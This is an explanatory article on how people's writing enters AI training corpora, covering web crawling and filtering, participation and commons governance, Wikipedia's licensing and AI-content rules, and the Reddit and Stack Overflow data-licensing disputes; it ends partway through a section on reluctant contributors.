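# Public participation in AI training data and the governance of human-contributed corpora

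## How people's text and speech reach AI training data

Public participation in AI training data covers the ways ordinary people supply, withhold or help choose the material AI models learn from. Developers assemble this material into a corpus, a collection of text, speech or other records used for training. People wrote much of the text used to train today's chatbots, and most of them wrote it for some other purpose, such as advertising a tractor or arguing a point. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its AI model Claude Opus 5 puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

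Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and much larger stage, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings or written rules to teach it how to respond.

### One page's route into a model

If a beekeeper posts a page in English about wintering hives on her own website, it will most likely reach a model through a web crawl, an automated copy of many web pages. The best-known public crawl comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff that has copied the web since 2008. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of its archive. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website says which automated visitors may copy which pages. Common Crawl's November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages, but the crawler cannot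 fetch everything, so it ranks addresses by how close they are to the centre of the web's network of links. A hobbyist's site therefore starts low in the queue. Common Crawl notes that prominent sites also tend to be underrepresented, because of robots.txt and because it limits the load it places on their servers.

AI companies disclose little about what happens next. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that models wrote. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published its entire procedure. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They extracted the text and discarded pages from blocklisted spam and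 adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language classifier did not label as English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents.

The team next removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents. They then removed near-copies, keeping the most recently crawled version, and cut long passages that recurred across the collection. They finished with 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the starting number. Much of the reduction came from removing repeat crawls of the same page, so the figure overstates how much writing was lost. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another English corpus built from Common Crawl, reports that removing exact copies alone reduced the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

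A quality filter, a program that scores documents as training material, then graded each page. Ettinger and colleagues had trained theirs to distinguish ordinary web text from collections of questions, instructions and answers, including logs of people's chatbot conversations. Pages that resemble a helpful reply therefore score well, which favours some writers over others. To set the share of each topic, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and fitted a formula to predict test results from the mixture. The best mixture leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, they dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In their example curve, the bottom 40% are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

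During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did follow. No one needs to have read the beekeeper's page for it to be used this way. Each of its tokens adds one term to the average every time the page appears, so the page counts in proportion to its length and its number of repeats. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks count for little by this measure, since they make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens.

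Other languages go through similar steps with different settings, and sometimes in a different order. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed Common Crawl for more than 1,000 languages and removed duplicates before filtering. If the program that identifies languages has no label for a language, the pipeline either drops the text or labels it as another language. Removing a large share of the text can still improve a model. For Swahili, the best model was trained on what remained after a confidence threshold removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili.

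### Examples and judgements in post-training

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers correct this partly with demonstration data, which are prompts paired with good answers for the model to imitate, and preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person judged better. A common method gives every answer a score *r* and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices and train the model to produce high-scoring answers. When raters disagree, the fitted scores move closer together, and a single scale does not record who disagreed with whom.

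Models now produce part of this material. Ettinger and colleagues used synthetic demonstrations containing long chains of reasoning. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result without a human rater. People still contribute, though their part is sometimes hard to see. For a 100-billion-token stage between pretraining and post-training, the team had a model rewrite posts and comments from academic forums on Reddit as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of that stage. The Reddit users contributed to this data even if the rewriting kept none of their sentences.

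### Four ways of contributing

Most contributors have their material copied without being asked. The law may permit this and the site may offer a way to object, but under an opt-out rule, anyone who doesn't object counts as having consented. Other people donate knowingly, such as the volunteers who read sentences aloud for Common Voice, Mozilla's dataset of recorded speech. Donation matters especially for speech, because a speech recogniser usually learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and the open web has few of those in most languages.

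Developers also ask people for answers or judgements, as when a rater compares two replies. The contributor knows the purpose, but the person who wrote the task has already chosen the question. Some people also publish material so that AI systems will learn from it. Common Crawl encourages this. In 2025 it used its blog to tell businesses why their content needs to be in AI training data, and in 2026 it offered site owners a free guide to checking that AI systems can reach their pages.

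Many cases fit more than one of these categories. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses. The volunteers donate the addresses, and Common Crawl copies the work of whoever wrote the pages, as it does with any other site. Chatbot users are also hard to classify. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British data policy organisation, points out that their prompts and feedback help to improve models, and doubts that a choice between opting in and opting out gives them much influence.

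### Who can decide what enters

*Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) defines data governance broadly, as the coordinated actions by which different actors create rules and norms for data. Five kinds of actor matter for a training corpus.

The contributor decides whether to publish, record or answer, and can sometimes withdraw. The platform, meaning the site or organisation that hosts contributions, sets the terms of access. It can block crawlers and sell the content it withholds from them. In its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, OpenAI describes partnerships that may include access to archives and metadata that aren't public. The beekeeper is both contributor and platform because she runs her own site, but someone who posts on a social network is only a contributor.

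Curators select, filter and weight the material. They include AI company staff and Common Crawl, which already selects material when it ranks web addresses. A community, such as the speakers of a language or the editors of an encyclopedia, can make decisions together only if it has some control over the material, for example by owning the recordings or holding seats on a board. Legislators decide what the others may do and what they must disclose. OpenAI published its summary because the European Union's AI Act requires one.

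### Consulting people and giving them a decision

Most writing on participation in AI borrows a distinction from American urban planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result:

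| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's verdict |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power |

Placation gives citizens a few seats on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain power at partnership, where they can negotiate, and under delegated power they hold most of the seats.

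Arnstein objected that consultation does not oblige officials to act on what they hear. The people who ask also choose the options. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option. Similarly, a rater choosing between two chatbot replies cannot vote for a reply she was not shown. Consultation does sometimes work. In Denver, residents persuaded planners to replace a consumer education scheme with the credit institutions that the neighbourhood lacked, but only because the planners were willing to listen.

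The evidence on AI suggests that most participation gives people little or no power over decisions. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed 12 people, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, and concluded that participation in commercial labs gave participants no decision-making power. The sample is small, and the interviews date from late 2022 and early 2023. A later essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details. The essay distinguishes consultative engagement, which informs someone else's decision, from governance authority, which is binding. A practical test is whether the curator can overrule the participants.

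Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification, since neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and the real world might have 150 rungs. The ladder is also hard to apply to training data because it measures a share in a common decision and has no rung for refusal. A site owner who blocks a crawler, for example, has complete control over her own pages but no say over the rest of the corpus.

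### Governing a corpus as a commons

To hold binding power over a corpus, contributors need an institution through which to use it. One candidate is the commons, a shared resource that a community governs under rules it can change. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) starts from the difference between a commons and open access. In 1968 Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone, where each herder gains the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage, so together they ruin it. The economist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin's pasture had no rules, whereas the users of many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems have made rules and kept them up for generations.

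Ostrom found eight features that long-lived commons tend to share: clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say in changing the rules for the people they affect, monitoring, graduated penalties, cheap ways to settle disputes, outside recognition of the right to organise, and nested layers of organisation for larger systems.

Unlike the grass on a shared pasture, a corpus is not used up when people copy it. Garrido-Merchán, following Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess, argues that its upkeep can still run out, because somebody has to provide the labour and money to document the corpus, host it and defend its licence. This explains why a corpus needs rules about contributing. It helps less with enforcement, because a company that has already downloaded a copy is hard to penalise.

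In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) allow for gated access as well as open sharing because of what they call the paradox of open: material that anyone may use can end up serving those with the most money and computers. Their open examples are Common Voice and Wikipedia, and their gated example is UK Biobank, which makes biomedical data available for research. They also count Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier corpus, as commons-based governance, although not all of its sources are open. That seems generous by Ostrom's standard, because publishing a corpus and its documentation lets outsiders inspect the rules but does not let the people who wrote the text change them.

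Shared rule-making also costs money. A crisis reporting system in Malawi, which the OECD essay's author works on, has community governance councils. Its costs for travel, translation and payments to participants exceed typical AI development budgets.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Imagine a language that makes up 0.01% of a crawl of 15 trillion tokens. All the figures in the table are invented.

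| Step | Tokens in the language | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers publish pages | Unknown | Contributors |
| A crawl copies some of them | 1.5 billion | Platforms allowed access, the crawl's operator chose the addresses, and the legislator permitted copying |
| A filter removes 60% | 600 million | Curator |
| The rest appears four times | 2.4 billion | Curator |

The sizes are realistic. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that three existing collections supplied about 588 million tokens of Somali before its own filtering. About 2.5 million of those came from Somali Wikipedia. Repeating documents is also ordinary, and Penedo and colleagues repeated some up to ten times.

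If the final training mix also holds 15 trillion tokens, the language's share has risen from 0.01% to 0.016%, while the amount of distinct text has fallen by 60%. The curator made both changes without any decision by the speakers as a community. Suppose the speakers now donate 60 million tokens of new writing. If the curator's filter had removed 50% of the text instead of 60%, it would have kept another 150 million tokens, two and a half times the donation.

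But the extra 150 million might be less useful than they appear. Penedo and colleagues found that text labeled as a small language is sometimes mostly in a larger related language, in some cases more than 90% of it. In 70% of their 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Sixty million tokens of letters, recipes and local news would add subjects that loosening the filter or repeating the data a fifth time could not.

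## Wikipedia's editors and the companies that train on their work

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia written and run by volunteers, known as editors, in more than 340 languages. Its text makes up a tiny part of a large English training corpus but is a major source for many small languages. Editors have more control over their text than most contributors to a corpus do, but that control does not extend to the copies companies make.

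### How editors decide what Wikipedia contains

Anyone may edit most pages, and anyone else may revise or undo the edit. Editors settle disputes by citing rules they wrote themselves. On the English edition, the largest, articles may contain only what readers could check in a reliable published source, and editors may not add their own discoveries. A subject usually meets the "notability" requirement for an article if independent sources have covered it in some depth. A beekeeper would not qualify because of her own website, but she might if two newspapers had profiled her. These rules keep out inventions and advertising, but also whatever journalists and scholars have not written about. Gaps in published writing therefore become gaps in the encyclopedia and then in the training corpus.

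An editor who thinks an article fails the test can nominate it for deletion. Others argue for about a week, and then an experienced editor, usually an administrator, judges which side has the better case under the rules. In principle, a large majority with poor reasons can lose. Administrators are volunteers chosen by other editors. They can delete or lock pages and block accounts, but their opinions about what an article should contain carry no extra weight.

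The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, mostly leaves content to the editors, who can sometimes get it to reverse other decisions too. In June 2025 it began testing AI-written summaries of articles, but it halted the test the same month after editors called the feature a "ghastly idea".

No such argument takes place before a company trains a model. The Foundation publishes complete copies of the text for anyone to download, and the developer alone decides which pages to keep and how often to repeat them. A developer can also leave Wikipedia out. A Chinese company, for example, might instead use Baidu Baike, a domestic encyclopedia subject to state censorship. Editors help choose some members of the Foundation's board, but nobody elects the people who design a training mix. Editors have something close to what Arnstein calls citizen control over the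 encyclopedia, but they have no place on her ladder of participation when it comes to training.

An editor who saves a change to Wikipedia keeps her copyright but grants everyone a licence she cannot revoke, so she cannot later withdraw her work. The licence has also protected editors against the site's operator, now the Wikimedia Foundation, because they can copy the text and leave. In 2002 a group of Spanish-language editors who feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising did this and started a rival, Enciclopedia Libre. Threatening to leave would not put the same pressure on an AI company, which could copy the new site as easily as the old one.

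### What the licence requires

Wikipedia's text is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it, including for profit, on two main conditions. The attribution condition requires users to name the source, link to the licence and mention any changes. A link to the article is enough to credit its authors, since each article has a public history of who wrote what. The share-alike condition requires anyone who publishes an adaptation, such as a rewritten article, to release it under the same licence so that others may adapt it in turn.

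Under the licence's own terms, these conditions do not apply to uses that the law already allows. In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission, and courts decide case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, a company can train on every article without crediting the editors. If it isn't, the company needs the licence, and a court might have to decide whether a model counts as an adaptation of the articles it was trained on. If it does, share-alike could apply to the whole model. Copyright also covers wording but not facts, so a chatbot that gives a mountain's height in its own words uses nothing that the licence covers.

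Whether a model can credit a source depends on how it got the information. A company can easily state in its documentation that it trained on Wikipedia, but crediting the right article in a particular answer is much harder. Training on every document adjusts the same internal numbers, and the finished model holds no record of which page each fact came from. The same fact has usually appeared on many pages. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute released in 2025, searches a model's training text for passages that match its answer word for word. This can expose copying, but a match does not prove that the model learned the point from that page, and a paraphrase produces no match.

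Many chatbots also use retrieval. When a user asks a question, they search the web, copy passages into the prompt alongside the question and base their reply on them. Because the software has the address of each page it fetched, it can credit the source with a link, though the page may not support the sentence the link is attached to.

### The Foundation's court brief

The difference between training and retrieval is central to the Foundation's brief in the New York Times case against OpenAI and Microsoft. A federal court in Manhattan is hearing that case together with similar suits from authors and publishers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the Foundation asked on 29 October 2026 for permission to file the brief in support of neither party. Judge Sidney Stein approved it and 55 others a week later, according to Hendrix (2026)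 in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

According to Rijo, the Foundation argues that scraping a page is not in itself a "use" under copyright law, that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, and that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The first two arguments help OpenAI, which already had the US government's support on training (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*), and the third helps the publishers. If Stein accepted all three, a chatbot that reproduced a passage it had fetched from Wikipedia would have to credit the article and keep the passage under the same licence, but training on the article would carry neither obligation.

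That line is awkward for editors who want credit, since most readers cannot tell which of the two has happened. The Foundation draws it there partly because it builds machine-learning tools for editors and wants to continue, which a narrow reading of fair use could prevent. It also warns, in a post quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, that blanket fair use could produce a more closed web with "a lack of available secondary source materials". That would hurt Wikipedia directly, because its rules require published sources and editors cannot check articles they cannot open. The prediction is the weak point of this argument, because publishers put up paywalls for many reasons and a ruling on retrieval might not change their minds.

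Three of the Foundation's lawyers and one outside lawyer signed the brief. The editors hold the copyright in what they wrote but are not parties to the case, and its outcome could determine what their licence is worth to them.

### Paid access, crawlers and readers

The Foundation sells fast, structured feeds of Wikipedia's text through a subsidiary, Wikimedia Enterprise. It cannot sell the editors' copyright because it does not own it, and the text remains free to copy. Reddit also sells access to its users' posts, but those posts are not under an open licence.

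On Wikipedia's 25th birthday in January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, alongside Google and several smaller firms (*Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. Edwards (2026) reports in *Wikipedia signs AI training deals with Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon* that the new customers had previously scraped Wikipedia without permission. The parties did not disclose the financial terms (*AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs*), so outsiders cannot compare what the companies pay with the costs they impose.

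The Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting them. It also reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. On these figures, a page view by a bot is about three and a half times as likely to be an expensive one as a page view by a person. The bots include search engines and other programs as well as AI crawlers. The site keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near readers, where they are cheap to serve. A crawler working through the whole encyclopedia also requests obscure pages, and those requests have to travel to the main data centres, which costs more.

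Human visits to Wikipedia have fallen. Around May 2025 the Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human but came from bots built to escape detection. After it reclassified the traffic from March to August, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. The Foundation attributed the decline to AI search and social media, but its figures don't show how much each contributed. If disguised bots also inflated the 2024 count, the true decline was smaller.

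A team at King's College London used a better design for isolating ChatGPT's effect, comparing six languages whose readers could use the chatbot with six whose readers could not. The university's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) reports that Wikipedia use has not fallen since ChatGPT's release in 2022, but grew more slowly in the languages where ChatGPT was available. This does not rule out a later fall, particularly since search engines now put AI answers above their links, where even people who never open a chatbot see them.

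Editors disagree about whether the Foundation should make deals with these companies. Supporters argue that the licence already allows commercial use, so refusing the money would not stop anyone from training on Wikipedia and would leave small donors paying for the servers that the crawlers use. Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia and still edits it, told the Associated Press in January 2026 that he was glad AI models trained on text curated by people, and that the companies should pay their share of the costs.

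Opponents of the deals object that volunteers wrote the articles for readers, and that a better feed improves products that answer questions in Wikipedia's place. People who never visit the site will not correct its mistakes or donate. Some also worry that the Foundation will depend on a few large customers and plan its work around them. Payment is better than unpaid scraping, as supporters say, but it can replace lost donations much more easily than lost editors. None of the published terms show that the deals bring any readers back.

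### Keeping chatbot text out

Editors control what future crawlers will find. The English edition took more than three years to decide what to do about chatbots. In 2023 its editors rejected a ban as too harsh, because some of them found the tools useful for drafting. Later proposals failed because editors agreed on the need for change but not on the details, according to an administrator cited in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). By August 2025 one reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and editors made it possible to delete blatant cases without the usual week of discussion. A guideline against generating whole new articles followed, and many editors treated it as a placeholder, as Adair explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

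On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors extended their restrictions on AI-generated text to existing articles. Editors may no longer use a language model to generate or rewrite article text. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the two exceptions: editors may accept a model's basic corrections to their own writing after checking them, and may use a model to translate an article from another language edition. Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, published by 404 Media, describes editors overwhelmed by reports about chatbot text and gives the vote as 40 to 2. Few editors voted, given that more than 100,000 people edit the site in a typical month, although any of them could have joined the discussion.

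The editors were trying to protect the encyclopedia, but their decision also affected the corpus that AI developers train on. Developers value Wikipedia because people have checked it. If chatbot text entered it unmarked, later models would be trained on earlier models' mistakes as though an editor had approved them.

Mistakes in AI-written articles are often hard to see. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches newcomers to edit, reviewed articles by its own participants. Of the articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written, only 7% cited sources that did not exist. In more than two thirds, the sources were real but did not support the claims they were cited for. A developer's quality filter is unlikely to catch this kind of error, because the text is fluent and the reference is real, so someone has to read the source to find it.

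Editors use software to find text that a chatbot may have written. Since December 2025 a filter has logged edits with features typical of chatbot writing, and since September 2026 another has looked for citations that a chatbot may have supplied. Since October 2026 all editions have also had a tool that warns people when they paste text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. Volunteers have compiled a guide to the signs of AI writing, such as promotional adjectives and bold type in odd places. A phrase like "Here is your Wikipedia article on" leaves little doubt that a chatbot wrote the text. Style is much weaker evidence, partly because the models learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's editors.

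Even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many articles if people wrote most of them. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two detectors so that they wrongly flagged about 1% of articles written before ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged around 5% of some 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. At that error rate, people probably wrote about 30 of the 150 or so flagged articles. If an editor ran the same detector on 3,000 articles of which only 15 came from a chatbot, it would still flag about 30 written by people, so at least two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

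People writing in a second language run a higher risk of being wrongly flagged as using AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays from an English exam for foreign students. Detectors have improved since then, but Wikipedia still has good reason to worry about driving away volunteers who write careful second-language English. Under the March 2026 rule, stylistic signs alone do not justify punishing an editor. Others should look at the editor's recent edits and at whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules, which also matters more than style to anyone who will learn from the article.

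### Greenlandic, Inuktitut and four African languages

All this depends on having enough editors who can read the text. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, looked at editions that lack them. When Kenneth Wehr, a German with academic expertise in Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic edition, it had about 1,500 articles. People who did not speak the language had written nearly all of them, many by pasting in machine translations. One article gave the population of Canada as 41. Wehr deleted almost everything and later asked for the edition to be closed.

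On 12 September 2025, the volunteer committee that opens and closes Wikipedia editions agreed to close the Greenlandic one. According to its statement, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the edition had one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades, for a language with roughly 60,000 speakers. The committee found that translation tools had "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language", and it moved the remaining content to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. The closure stops new errors from entering future copies of Wikipedia, though older copies and crawls still contain earlier ones. It also removes a place where Greenlanders might have written. Greenlandic speakers seem to have played little part in building the edition and only slightly more in closing it.

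Judah found similar problems elsewhere. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related Inuit language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-made passages. This estimate doesn't apply to the whole edition, because the audit left out very short pages. The audit is still stronger evidence than the African figures, because someone examined the pages, while those figures are the impressions of people who know their editions well.

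The worry is that such pages will make the next translators worse. It could happen like this:

1. A translator that has seen little Inuktitut invents words or chooses wrong ones.
2. Someone who cannot read Inuktitut pastes the result into Wikipedia, and no fluent editor corrects it.
3. A developer collects the page. The edition's name labels it as Inuktitut, and Wikipedia's reputation makes it look like good text. OpenAI, for example, used Wikipedia as one of its standards of quality when it filtered web pages for GPT-3.
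4. Software pairs sentences in the article with sentences in its English counterpart, as Schwenk and colleagues did for 85 languages in *WikiMatrix* (2019). A machine translation follows its original closely, so it may pair better than an article that a speaker wrote independently.
5. A new translator trains on the pairs and learns to produce the invented words. Someone pastes its output into Wikipedia.

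Machine-translation errors do more harm in languages with less written text. A model that minimises the average of −log *p* will, given enough capacity, assign each word a probability equal to its share in the data. Suppose speakers have written the correct word for January 300 times and machine-translated pages contain a wrong one 500 times, in similar sentences. The model will give the wrong word a probability of 500/800, or 62.5%, and will choose it whenever it picks the more likely of the two. In a language with 300,000 correct uses and the same 500 errors, the wrong word would get a probability of less than 0.2%.

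Machine-translated text can be useful in training data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, improved translation systems by taking sentences that people had written in the target language and machine-translating them back into the source language. The systems were then trained to turn the clumsy machine text into the good human text. The Inuktitut pages reverse this, pairing human-written English with machine-translated Inuktitut, so the model learns to produce the worse, machine-translated text.

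Only part of the loop has been observed. Wehr and the committee saw the bad Greenlandic pages, and the magazine examined the Inuktitut ones. Bad text also reaches training collections. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer et al., 2022) checked samples from 205 collections gathered from the web, including some from Wikipedia, and found at least 15 with no usable text. The last step, in which the bad pages make machine translators worse, is inferred. Judah's investigation did not compare two translators trained on the same data, one with the machine-made pages and one without. Bad Greenlandic from a current machine translator isn't enough to show the effect, because a shortage of good text would produce it on its own. Nobody knows how large the effect has been, but the mechanism is plausible, and for a language with very few other sources it would be reckless to wait for the experiment before acting.

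### AI drafts in Welsh

A project at the National Library of Wales suggests that the problems in Greenlandic came less from the software than from a lack of readers. With the approval of Welsh Wikipedia's editors, the library used AI to draft articles for the site, and Welsh speakers corrected them. Someone who knew the right word for January would therefore have seen a wrong one before a crawler collected it.

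Welsh had advantages that Greenlandic lacks. The 2021 census counted about 538,000 Welsh speakers in Wales, Welsh Wikipedia has existed since 2003, and the Welsh parliament publishes its proceedings in Welsh and English, which gives translation software many professional translations to train on. The Welsh drafts were therefore probably better to begin with, and the project is not evidence of what a Greenlandic version with one administrator would achieve.

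Any small edition could limit the number of drafts it accepts to what its volunteers can correct. If a draft takes ten minutes to correct, a volunteer with five hours a week can correct 30. An institution that generated 300 drafts a week would need ten such volunteers. With fewer, it would have to slow down or publish articles that no speaker of the language had read.

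## Reddit and Stack Overflow users who objected to the sale of their posts

Reddit is a network of discussion forums, called subreddits, run by volunteer moderators. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's technical questions. In 2024 the companies that operate the two sites began selling AI developers access to users' posts. The users had less power to object than Wikipedia's editors because the company that hosted their posts also set the rules and kept the money.

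### What the platforms sold

In February 2024, Reddit announced an agreement that gave Google a continuous feed of posts, which Google could use to train models and to show Reddit discussions in its products. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* gives the price as roughly $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a similar agreement in May for an undisclosed sum. Before its stock market listing that year, Reddit told investors that its data licences were worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years.

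These sums are small compared with Reddit's advertising income. According to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), Reddit took in $805 million in the second quarter of 2026 and had 130 million daily users. At that rate, Google's annual payment is under 2% of Reddit's revenue, or about 46 cents per daily user. An equal share would therefore have satisfied few of the people who objected.

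Reddit did not need its users' permission to sell their posts. Under its user agreement, people keep the copyright in their posts but give Reddit a free, perpetual and irrevocable licence that it can pass on to other companies. Many users had accepted those terms years before chatbots became popular.

Stack Overflow's users had made their answers available to everyone under the same Creative Commons licence as Wikipedia's text. The company could still charge for a fast, structured feed of those answers, and in 2024 it announced agreements with Google and OpenAI but did not publish the prices. It now calls the product Stack Data Licensing. An advertisement alongside Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers "decades of verified, technical knowledge" to improve AI.

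### Closed forums and altered answers

In June 2023 moderators made thousands of subreddits private, mainly to protest new charges for software that connects to Reddit. The charges threatened the independent apps many moderators used. AI was one of Reddit's reasons for the charges. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had said that Reddit should not give its data to the world's largest companies for free. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) puts the number of closed subreddits at over 8,000 and describes the closures as a protest against Reddit's dealings with AI companies, which is only partly right.

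Making a subreddit private hides it from readers and crawlers, but Reddit still has every post. Reddit warned moderators that it could replace those who refused to reopen their subreddits, and most reopened within weeks. Reddit went ahead with the charges, and Apollo, a popular independent app, shut down at the end of June. In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get its approval before making a public subreddit private.

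Stack Overflow's moderators also went on strike in June 2023. The company had told them that, in most cases, they could no longer remove posts just because they suspected a chatbot had written them. Like Wikipedia's editors, the moderators wanted to keep unreliable machine-written text off the site. They returned in August after negotiating a new policy, so they gained much more from their strike than Reddit's moderators did.

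The users who protested against the OpenAI agreement in May 2024 were less successful. Some deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages, but moderators restored the text and suspended some of the accounts for a week. The licence allowed the restoration, and programmers who relied on the answers had good reason to want them back. Deleting the answers couldn't have kept them out of AI training anyway, since Stack Overflow had published complete copies of its archive for years.

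That July the company put new copies behind a login and asked downloaders to declare that they would not use the copies to train a language model. This helped protect the product it was selling, but contributors still could not refuse the sale.

### The agreements and lawsuits in late 2026

In July 2026 Reddit was considering whether to renew its agreement with Google, its largest customer, because Google's AI answers were taking away visitors, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google por culpa de la* (2026). Huffman also criticised those answers publicly, calling Reddit "the antidote to an automated web", as PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026) reports. Investors wanted Reddit to sell more data. Its shares fell 21% after it reported second-quarter results without announcing any new agreements, even though revenue had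 grown by 61%.

Reddit is also suing companies that it says took posts without paying. It accuses Anthropic of sending bots to copy posts for training its Claude models. Anthropic tried to have a federal court treat the dispute as a copyright case, but in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to a California state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Reddit's five claims include breach of contract and interference with its servers. The choice of law matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in other cases, is a defence to copyright claims but not to breach of contract.

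Thompson's order describes Anthropic as bound by Reddit's user agreement, but it relies on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer. The state court has not yet decided who is right.

Reddit filed the second suit in October 2025 against the AI search company Perplexity and several data collectors, including SerpApi, which copies Google's search results. Reddit argues that they got around technical barriers protecting copyrighted posts. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, objects that the copyright belongs to Reddit's users and that SerpApi copied pages from Google. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) had already called the suit a threat to the open web. Google's own similar suit was dismissed in July 2026 with permission to refile.

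A federal judge in Manhattan let most of Reddit's scraping case continue, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Reddit can pursue claims against both Perplexity and SerpApi, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026).

Reddit users might gain some privacy if the company wins its case against Anthropic, which is based partly on privacy promises Reddit made to them. But Reddit's lawsuits would not give users a share of the licence fees or a right to refuse a sale.

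### Contributors who would withdraw if asked

Some contributors would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and had the choice. Ajmani and colleagues call such a person a "reluctant data contributor". The team interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers.

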